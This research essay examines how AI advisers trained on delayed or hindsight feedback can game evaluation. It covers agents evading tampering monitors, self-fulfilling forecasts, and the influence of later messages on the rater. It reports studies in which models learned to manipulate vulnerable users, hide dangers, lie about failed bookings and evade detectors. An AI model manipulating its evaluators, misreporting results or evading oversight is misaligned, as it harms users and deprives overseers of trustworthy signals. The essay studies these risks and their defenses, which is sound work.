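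The most direct remedy is a measurement that the agent can neither write nor access. The MONA team had a separate set of good tests in the programming experiment but used them only to check the results. Training on those tests would have removed the reward for writing trivial ones. But developers often lack such a measurement and rely on the agent for part of the evaluation because checking everything themselves would take too long.

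Penalizing detected tampering through the reward is riskier, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor, as in the malicious code example. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. If developers use the monitor only to decide whether to halt training, there is less pressure on the agent to evade it.

### Making the advice come true

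Hiding and tampering make the record differ from the facts, and a better instrument could detect the difference. An agent can also change the facts to match its advice. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower has a high risk of default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

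Paying a forecaster for accuracy gives it a reason to influence the outcome, because an honest forecaster's expected Brier payment is lowest when the event has a 50% chance of happening and highest when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

| Chance of the event | Average payment for an honest forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
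| 100% | 1.00 |

A forecaster who raises the chance of an event from 50% to 90%, and then honestly reports 90%, gains 0.16. Lowering the chance to 10% and reporting that would earn the same. An adviser who tells a buyer that an item has a 0.3 chance of suiting her would gain 0.21 by making sure it doesn't, for example by sending her the wrong instructions. Choosing another strictly proper rule doesn't solve this, because under any such rule the expected payment for an honest report is a convex function of the probability and is always highest at 0 or 1.

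The forecast can also change the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same formula can describe a student's chance of finishing a course when she asks an adviser for a forecast. Suppose she has a 60% chance if the adviser says 50%, and each point the adviser adds to the forecast raises her real chance by 0.3 points because encouragement helps.

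| What the adviser says | Her real chance after hearing it | Average Brier payment |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 0.766 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.770 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.775 |

If μ is the student's advantage over even odds (0.1 here) and ε is the effect of the forecast (0.3), the forecast that matches the probability it produces lies μ/(1 − ε) above one half. Perdomo and colleagues call it performatively stable, because retraining the model on the resulting outcomes would give the same forecast. The forecast with the best expected score lies μ/(1 − 2ε) above one half, which is further from one half whenever ε is positive. They call it performatively optimal, although it overstates the student's chance by 7.5 points. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards honest reports only when the report doesn't affect the event. Here it rewards exaggeration, since a more confident forecast makes the outcome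 more predictable.

Retraining on new outcomes often leads to the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the forecasts don't affect the world too strongly. Without those conditions, the forecast may never settle.

A stable forecast can still be a bad one. Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate and 30% at a high one. A bank that predicts 30% and charges the high rate will be right, and so will a bank that predicts 10% and charges the ordinary rate. The first bank's records don't show that its forecast caused the extra defaults. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) argues that many real predictions have this self-fulfilling element, and it gives an example in which searching for stable forecasts leads to the worst-scoring one.

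Accuracy checks may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape events and still make forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes, and discusses whether such forecasts are worth having. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, a measure drifts away from what it was meant to track, whereas the first bank's forecast matches its results perfectly.

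Some forecasts prevent the event they predict. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health action and then looks wrong in hindsight. Suppose an outbreak has a 90% chance if officials do nothing and a 20% chance if they act, and they act only on forecasts above 60%. If the score is one minus the squared error, a forecaster who says 90% prompts them to act and scores 0.35 on average. One who says 60% scores 0.82 on average, because officials do nothing and the outbreak usually happens. The scoring rule therefore favors the forecast that leaves people more likely to fall ill.

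Most of the projects with Brier scores train forecasters on events that are already over. This avoids both problems, since no model can change the result of a past election. The problems return when the model advises on live decisions and developers keep training it on how accurate it was.

Foresight approval offers some protection because an overseer who reads a plan to sabotage a purchase can reject it. But she can't reject all influence on the world, since useful advice is supposed to change what happens. If finishing the course is good for the student, she is better off hearing 75% than 60%, even though 75% is less accurate.

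Liang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by scoring how well the customer does instead of how well the assistant predicted it. An assistant that made sure a purchase failed would earn −1, even if it had confidently forecast the failure. An assistant that turned a doubtful purchase into a good one would earn its score by helping the customer, provided that her idea of a good purchase is still her own.

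## When the agent can change the person who judges later

An assistant that can't alter a purchase or the record of it may still change the customer who later rates it. Delaying the rating lets her find out how things went, but it also gives the assistant more time to influence her. This didn't matter in the shop experiments, since the adviser said nothing after the sale. A real assistant often stays in contact, and each message can change how the customer judges what she bought.

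### Four routes to a kinder rating

An agent can raise a late rating in four ways without making the result any better.

| Route | What changes | In the buyer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting a bad result | Her explanation of the failure | The assistant blames the poor picture on broadcasters |
| Shifting what she wants | Her idea of a good result | After weeks of talk about sound quality, she no longer cares about 8K |
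| Building trust or dependence | Her attitude to the assistant | She relies on it every day and doesn't like to mark it down |
| Affecting who stays | Which customers give a rating | Disappointed customers delete the app before it asks them |

Reinterpretation differs from hiding a failure in that she knows something went wrong. For an item with a 0.3 chance of suiting her, overclaiming has an average hindsight score of −0.4 and honest advice scores 0. If the agent's later messages add c to the average rating for overclaiming, it scores higher than honest advice once c exceeds 0.4.

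If the agent can only explain away failures, and seven in ten sales fail, it has to add more than 0.57 to each bad rating, which turns a −1 into about −0.43. Training can therefore favour overclaiming even when the buyer stays clearly dissatisfied with every bad purchase. In closer cases, such as an item with a 0.45 chance of suiting her, c has to exceed only 0.1.

Goodwill that raised every rating equally wouldn't change which adviser scores higher. But customers who buy a television have reasons to come back, such as setting it up or complaining about it, while those who buy nothing may not. An adviser that sells more by overclaiming therefore gets more chances to improve its rating.

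Customers who leave before the survey can raise the average rating without anyone changing their mind. Of every ten customers who buy on the overclaimed advice, three are pleased and seven are disappointed. If five of the seven leave before the survey, the remaining ratings average +0.2.

### When influence grows and when it fades

Whether c grows over time depends on how often the agent talks to the evaluator and how fast the effect wears off. Suppose, using invented figures, that the effect of any message on her rating fades by a fifth each week. One assistant explains the failure away in week 1, adding 0.5 to her rating, and then stays silent. Another chats with her every week, adding 0.1 each time.

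| Week of the rating | Overclaiming score after one explanation, then silence | Overclaiming score with weekly chats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| 8 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| 12 | −0.36 | 0.07 |

Waiting makes the rating of the silent assistant more accurate but distorts the rating of the talkative one. With weekly chats, c approaches a ceiling of 0.5. If the effect faded by 30% a week, the ceiling would be 0.33, which is too low for overclaiming to win.

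Evidence from outside the conversation also reduces c. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer hard questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. They told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much people had come to rely on the assistant.

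When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the study treats the two as equally persuasive. People mostly began with high trust and lowered it only when they saw errors. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A buyer gets this kind of feedback on seeing that a television lacks 8K, but someone who took advice about a friendship may get it only from the assistant, or not at all.

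### Whose preferences should count

The utility formula behind RLHS gives the user a fixed set of preferences, θ. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, which consists of states, actions, the odds of moving between states, and a reward. In their version, an action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next θ, with odds

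T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. They define θ broadly, to include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The same event can then earn different rewards depending on which version of the person scores it.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rather never see them, and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. The total score for showing him conspiracy theories for three steps depends on whether it is based on Bob's judgment before or after he became a believer.

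| Who scores the three steps | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 |

In hindsight, Bob rates the AI by the preferences he has at the end. Carroll and colleagues warn that using these final preferences gives the AI "carte blanche" for influence, because Bob's earlier objections don't affect the score. The AI can raise its score by changing his preferences even if the episode lasts one step. Carroll and colleagues also put standard RLHF in this category, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. Rating in hindsight means the rater doesn't have to forecast the outcome, but the agent has still influenced the rater.

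The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Whose preferences score the agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Making her easier to please pays off |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | She can't change her mind, and her later self may be miserable |
| Those she would have developed without the AI | The AI earns nothing for helping her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
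| The person's at each moment, with the AI barred from altering how they develop | Doing little or nothing may be the best policy |
| The person's at each moment, one step at a time | Some influence pays off immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| All versions, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

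Carroll and colleagues argue that the third row is less safe than it may look, because an agent that serves her original wishes can still have a reason to change them. Their example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there after he finds that he hates the life. The AI changes his preferences in order to satisfy his original ambition.

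The mathematics doesn't show which changes are legitimate. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who hates piano practice until she can play, and in that case most people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid judging which changes are legitimate. That judgment is easy in the shop example. If a customer asked for 8K, the score should probably be based on that preference unless something other than the adviser changed her mind.

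The paper also shows that optimizing over a longer period makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the agent more time to make up for any reward lost by influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues study a simple model where a person can switch permanently to a second set of preferences. They prove that an agent scored at each moment will cause the switch if it optimizes over a long enough period and the person's long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

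A longer horizon can also discourage influence. A system that counts only today's clicks will choose clickbait, but one that also counts later effects will avoid it because clickbait erodes users' trust in the site. The same applies to an adviser whose customers eventually see through its excuses.

### Incentives that stay hidden until the training changes

Training an agent to care only about the present can fail to prevent the problem, even without any change to the reward, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied systems whose outputs change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making its readership more predictable. It can make its readership more predictable by changing what readers like (the second route in the buyer's case)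 or by driving away those who are hard to predict (the fourth).

They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there. To test for this, they built a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. An agent trained only on its present reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, because selection favoured those that had set themselves up for later reward.

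Selection wasn't the only cause. Q-learning, a learning method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs when set to ignore all future reward. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so it credited the reward for cooperating one step earlier to cooperating now.

In a simulated news service, where readers came to like whatever they saw, population-based training improved accuracy and moved readers' interests further and faster. The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps typically only one type of reader was left. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%.

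This matters for any developer who trains an assistant one reply at a time and then keeps whichever version has the best ratings after a month. The training doesn't reward a version for changing its users so that they rate it higher later, but choosing between versions favours one that happens to do so. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove such incentives by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This worked in the simple games but not in the news service.

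### Simulated users in 2024

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* also tested whether Llama-3-8B would learn which simulated users it could influence. In one set of conversations, users asked for help with temptations such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs up when the assistant encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users would do this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

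A developer would struggle to detect this from average ratings. If manipulation moved those users from the worst rating to the best, the average would rise by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In another setting that resembles hindsight feedback, a simulated user who was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice, acted on it, and then rated the rest of the conversation. The simulation gave users who took the harmful action a good experience at first, so they rated the assistant higher. The model learned to leave out the dangers and greatly raised the share of users who went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and its results depend on a simulator that rewarded the harmful choice. Still, it shows that feedback given after a user acts can reward harmful advice if the user has felt the pleasure but not yet the harm.

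The countermeasures had mixed results. Making standard safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

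### What repeated conversations do to people

Since 2025, researchers have run trials that follow real people over repeated conversations with AI. The largest study of flattery, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three AI advisers or to none for three weeks. One adviser affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants with an adviser discussed personal matters with it every other day.

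By the end, people with the affirming adviser were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people with the neutral adviser did (0.19 standard deviations). The affirming group was also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). Both effects are small. A random person from the affirming group would favour friends and family less than a random person from the neutral group only about 55% of the time.

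People felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the affirming adviser, even though the software erased each conversation before the next. An adviser can therefore become more welcome without remembering the person. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming adviser. They were more likely than the rest to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging adviser were more likely to praise its objectivity.

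Several other trials point the same way, though their designs leave more room for doubt:

- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Perceived competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on whether the AI had personal information about them. Everyone talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how much these views would have changed without one.
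- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with AI that avoided one. The first kind raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 8.5.
- *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed conversations over a month. Signs of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed near 7%. The assistant was helping people to reject misinformation, so part of the extra agreement may have been deserved.

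The trial by Akbulut and colleagues also illustrates the fourth route. The researchers dropped anyone who missed a daily session, so the measures after day five come only from people willing to have five conversations. An app that surveys its remaining users after a year has the same problem on a larger scale.

People's ratings of an AI can also differ from their willingness to use it again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) let people choose to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI in future, whichever partner they had first chosen. The paper also reports a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, in which daily conversations shifted preferences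 from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal.

A result from a single conversation seems to point the other way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People rated AI advisers as far more trustworthy than human ones, by 0.92 standard deviations, but average donations didn't differ significantly. They were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. This is good evidence that trust doesn't always change behaviour. It is less reassuring about hindsight feedback, which relies on ratings, because the ratings did change. People also judged advisers who agreed with them to be less manipulative.

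None of these trials measured c, because none asked people to rate earlier advice again after more conversations with the adviser who gave it. As a rough guide to the size of c, the 0.37-point shift equals about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. An effect that large would make overclaiming worthwhile for the agent when the item has a 0.45 chance of suiting the buyer, but not when the chance is 0.3. The AI systems in these trials weren't trained to improve later ratings, and such training could make the effect larger.

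### A later evaluator who never met the agent

Developers could ask a stranger to score the outcome. She would see what the buyer asked for, what the buyer bought and how it performed, but none of the conversation. The agent can't win her trust or explain the failure to her. It also can't tailor its persuasion to her, because it knows nothing about her. The 2024 study of simulated users gives this as the reason for considering paid raters harder to exploit than users. If she receives a record of every sale, her scores will include customers who left.

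She is less accurate than the buyer would be without the agent's influence. Suppose she misjudges one outcome in five, in either direction. Overclaiming then scores −0.24 on average instead of −0.4, still below honest advice. Her random mistakes shrink the gap but don't reverse the order, whereas a persuaded buyer's rating could reverse it.

Her separation is hard to maintain when only the buyer knows the outcome. If the stranger relies on the buyer's account of the television, and the buyer now blames the broadcasters, the stranger hears the agent's excuse too. Someone also has to decide whether the stranger should apply the buyer's original wishes or the buyer's present ones, which is Carroll's question again. The main loss is access to private experience, since a stranger can check a television for 8K but can't tell whether a new career suits someone.

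### Keeping the agent's later messages out of the rating

Another remedy is to keep the buyer as the judge but stop the agent from talking to her between the advice and the rating. A separate service could answer her questions, and a survey that doesn't come from the agent could collect her rating. The agent then can't make excuses before she rates its advice, and it has less time to build her trust.

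Keeping the assistant silent after the recommendation does nothing about the original conversation. An adviser could learn to warn the buyer that the picture takes a month to settle, so that she already has an excuse for a poor picture when she turns the television on. Silence also deprives her of help. An assistant that knows what it recommended may be the best one to fix a bad setting, and for medical advice, a month without follow-up could be dangerous.

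Developers could limit that drawback by withholding messages from a few randomly chosen customers. The gap in ratings between these customers and the rest, after accounting for any real difference in how their purchases turned out, would directly estimate c. If the estimate were near zero, developers could let the agent keep sending messages. None of these studies includes such a test.

### Objectives that ignore effects through the evaluator

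Another option is to leave the agent in contact with the person and change what its training rewards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) define delicate state as a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They score an action by its effect on the reward through every path except those through the delicate state. To calculate this, they set the delicate state to the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

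In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

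For the buyer, the delicate state would be her standards and her attitude to the adviser. Training would use the rating she would have given the television if those had developed as they would under a default adviser, perhaps an honest one that says nothing after the sale. That sets c to 0, so overclaiming scores −0.4 again. The calculation must exclude only the adviser's effects on her standards and attitude. If it also excluded the effect on her belief that the item would suit her, the adviser would get neither blame for a bad purchase nor credit for a good one, because advice works only by influencing the person who hears it.

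Training needs a rating that nobody observes, since the same buyer can't both hear the adviser's later messages and not hear them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, so developers need a simulation or a rough substitute. One substitute is to record the buyer's preferences before the conversation and use them throughout. That is practical for a customer who wants 8K, but it brings back the risk of holding people to wishes they have outgrown.

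Removing an agent's incentive to influence someone doesn't prevent influence as a side effect. The researchers tested their method in Krueger's news service, where it slowed the change in readers' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations moved them a little, because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. The method is safe only where unintended influence does little damage. If the article a reader finds most interesting is also the one most likely to radicalize him, an agent that only tries to interest him will still do that damage.

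An objective that ignores how an assistant changes its user also gives up influence that people want. A tutor, or an assistant that helps someone drink less, succeeds partly by changing what its user enjoys and expects of herself. If the assistant gets no credit for those changes, it would learn to help only in ways that would have suited her before she changed.

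## How far a simulated outcome can stand in for a real one

Path-specific objectives and hindsight feedback can both rely on simulation. Simulation avoids the delay and harm of real consequences, and it can be cheap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its simulated user produces 100 usable conversations for $0.11. Simulation can also show what would have happened if the user had chosen differently, which no record of the user's real life contains.

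### Options the user did not take

This matters most when the advice is to do nothing. Suppose an adviser warns a buyer off an item, and she stays away.

| | Honest warning | False warning |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance that the item suits her | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| What she observes afterwards | Nothing | Nothing |
| Average value of the purchase she didn't make | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| What the warning was worth to her | +0.4 | −0.2 |

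Real hindsight can't show a buyer whether the warning that stopped her purchase was true. If a false warning convinced her that the purchase had a 0.1 chance of turning out well, she believes that it saved her an average of 0.8, and she may thank the adviser for years. A world model with the right odds can simulate the purchase she didn't make, so the evaluator can see what she lost by following the warning. The same applies to a patient who decides against an operation or an employee who stays in her job.

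Simulations are hardest to check when they cover an option the user did not take. Developers can compare them only with the experience of other people who took that option, and those people may have chosen it because it suited them better.

### Errors that average out and errors that training finds

Liang and colleagues divide their simulator into a world model and a human behaviour model, or user model. The world model determines how the state of the world changes and what the user can observe of it. The user model determines how she acts and how her beliefs change. Errors in the two models have different effects.

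To see the effect of a wrong world model, suppose that plain televisions suit 60% of a shop's customers and smart televisions suit 40%. Purchases are worth +1 or −1, as before. The agent starts out recommending the two equally often, and training follows the ideal RLHF formula with β = 5. (All figures are invented.)

| World model | Simulated value, plain | Simulated value, smart | Smart recommendations after training | Average real value to customers |
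|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.20 | −0.20 | 12% | 0.15 |
| Reverses one result in five at random | 0.12 | −0.12 | 23% | 0.11 |
| Overrates both kinds by 10 points | 0.40 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.15 |
| Puts smart televisions at 70% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 73% | −0.09 |

Random reversals slow the learning, but the better product still comes out ahead. Overrating both kinds of television equally does not affect the choice between them, although it makes buying look better than not buying. Overrating only smart televisions teaches the agent to recommend the worse product, and running more simulations would only reinforce that mistake.

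The last world model can satisfy the independence condition, so the agent gains nothing by making the model's error worse. But the agent can still exploit the error by steering customers towards whatever the model overrates.

Errors in a world model's estimates can mislead training even when they look like noise across a catalogue. Suppose ten products are all worth 0 on average, and the model's estimate for each is off by a fixed random amount, typically 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.31, and training will favour that product even though it is no better than the rest.

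Errors in the user model's buying decisions are usually milder, because they change the size of a penalty without changing its sign. If 90% of real customers act on an overclaimed pitch for the item with a 0.3 chance, the average harm is 0.36. If only 10% of simulated customers act on it, the score falls by 0.04. Overclaiming still lowers the agent's score, but a small reward for sounding enthusiastic could outweigh the penalty.

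The simulated customer often rates the service too, and ratings that are too high are harmless only if the error is the same for all customers. Suppose simulated buyers rate the service 0.36 too high and non-buyers rate it accurately. Overclaiming then scores −0.04 instead of −0.4, which almost closes the gap with honest advice.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

The most extensive comparison of simulated and real users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers who are normally played by a language model. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers across the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, and the researchers compared their conversations and ratings.

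Their index averages six scores for how closely a simulator matches people, covering its style, how it shares information, how it seeks clarification, its reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and its ratings of the service. For each behaviour, the score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the index. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The figures for GPT-4o show the kind of gap involved.

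| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to a new approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who gave it more information and complained less. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made some behaviours more humanlike but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

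Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-5.1 more closely as a rater and found that it overrated the service by 18% of the scale. On a scale from −1 to 1 that is 0.36, the figure used in the example of uneven generosity. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 overrates the service more after a failure, which is what would matter for training.

The mismatch also varies between groups of people. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. They sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers, then measured the average gap between that rate and its success rate with people. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

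With American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and on 39.0% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the first gap probably arose because the researchers picked tasks on which five simulated attempts had failed, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. Luck is less likely to explain the second gap, since the agent's success rate across all the shop tasks was about 68% with the same simulator.

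These studies measure how customers behave, but for persuasive agents it matters more whether a simulated customer changes her mind when a real one would. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one credited and one not, and asked eight models to judge each reply as if they had written the post. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

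Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many. Confident wording was associated with slightly more success among people (an odds ratio of 1.07) but made no reliable difference to the models. If the same holds for sales talk, a simulation could miss the harm done when a confident tone sways a real buyer. The human labels are imperfect, though, because a reply can change someone's mind without getting credit.

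Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracked people's beliefs after each message from a persuasive AI. Roughly half of the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted early and then partly reverted. Ordinary language models simulating these people scored 64.7 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80.0 for real people. A simulator that kept explicit probabilities for related beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81.3. Another language model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of beliefs. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuader looked most effective, so an agent trained against one simulator might learn tactics that would not work on another.

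Simulating a particular person is even harder. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a 2025 study, tested language models that had detailed personal information about real people. The average correlation between a model's answers and the person's own was only 0.20, and the personal information made the answers only modestly more accurate. This makes Liang and colleagues' suggestion of giving the simulation a model of each user less promising.

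Their own check was much more favourable. The simulated customer's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. It also picked the store that most people preferred in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true rate of agreement could be as low as 74%. The shop is also easier to simulate than most cases, because a customer with one absolute requirement has little room to behave unpredictably.

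### Whether training on simulated users helps real ones

An imperfect simulator may still be good enough to train on. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, kept everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the results.

Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a language model role-playing the user. The assistant's training scores rose, but people preferred it to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulated user was instead a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark, using a larger simulator helped only when it was fine-tuned.

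People gave these preferences after a conversation, so they are immediate feedback. They show that realistic practice makes an assistant more pleasing to real users, but not that its advice turns out better. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users and used a more objective measure, which was how much closer the assistant got to a reference description by asking real people questions. Similarity rose by 0.035 with the trained assistant, about double the 0.018 with the untrained one.

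Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. In *UserRL* (2025), agents tended to do better with five computer science students than with simulated users, because the students sometimes gave hints. Simulated users that are more helpful than real ones are harder to fix. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested agents on simulated users who gave less information than ideal ones. On one benchmark, small agents that had trained with such users had a smaller drop in performance than the others, but only because they had started lower.

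### Sounding like a customer and predicting her purchase

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of two projects from that year that train simulators to be hard to tell from people. It rewards a simulator when a judge model takes its message for the real user's. Human judges picked the simulated message over the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% of the time on Reddit. The researchers capped the reward because the simulator had begun producing messages that the judge model found more human than real ones.

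Gul and colleagues also require the simulated user to pursue an assigned goal. They count a conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly, passes basic quality checks and is classified as real by at least one of three detectors. By that test, 46.2% of their simulator's conversations were valid, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. They had to keep retraining the detector, because a simulator trained against a fixed one learned to evade it within 75 steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns.

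Neither test measures whether the simulated person's purchase would have worked out. Two simulators of television buyers could both write messages that pass for a real customer's, even if one has 70% of the buyers send thanks and 30% complain, and the other does the reverse. A judge who knew that the television suits three buyers in ten could tell that the first simulator was less realistic, but a judge who knew only how customers write could not. Getting the proportions right takes data on how purchases turn out, and the chat logs and forum threads behind these simulators mostly record what people typed.

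A realistic user model can make a bad world model more dangerous, because an evaluator who reads a convincing thank-you note has no reason to question how likely the good outcome was. It is safer to determine the outcome first, using product data or records of returns, and let the language model write only the customer's reaction.

### When agent and simulator share their mistakes

An agent and a simulator that learned from the same text may hold the same false beliefs. Suppose each mistakes 20% of unsuitable products for suitable ones. The simulator exposes four out of five of the agent's bad recommendations if their mistakes are unrelated, and none if their mistakes are identical. This can happen without the agent misleading anyone, and the independence condition doesn't rule it out, because that condition concerns only what the agent says to the user.

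Using a simulator from another company may not help much. Chen and colleagues' eight models came from several companies, yet their judgments agreed with one another considerably more than any model's agreed with people's. Those judgments were about persuasion, and the models' beliefs about products may overlap less. Seshadri and colleagues found that results varied least when GPT-4o played both agent and customer, and suggested that closer alignment between the two may make evaluation more stable. However, they had only three runs for each customer model, and shared errors could also produce stable results.

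A simulator's mistakes are easier to detect when the agent doesn't share them. If an agent believes smart televisions are worse but learns to recommend them because the simulator overrates them, its claims diverge from its beliefs. Developers could detect this by comparing the two, as the Bullshit Index does. When the agent shares the simulator's mistake, its beliefs, its advice and the simulated outcome all agree, so only real outcomes can reveal the problem.

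Sharing weights between the agent and the simulator adds another risk if training changes both. The model could then raise its score by predicting more favorable outcomes. Liang and colleagues used the assistant's own model as the simulator in one version, but they avoided this risk by collecting the preference data before training the assistant. Developers who generate simulations during training would need to keep the simulator's weights fixed.

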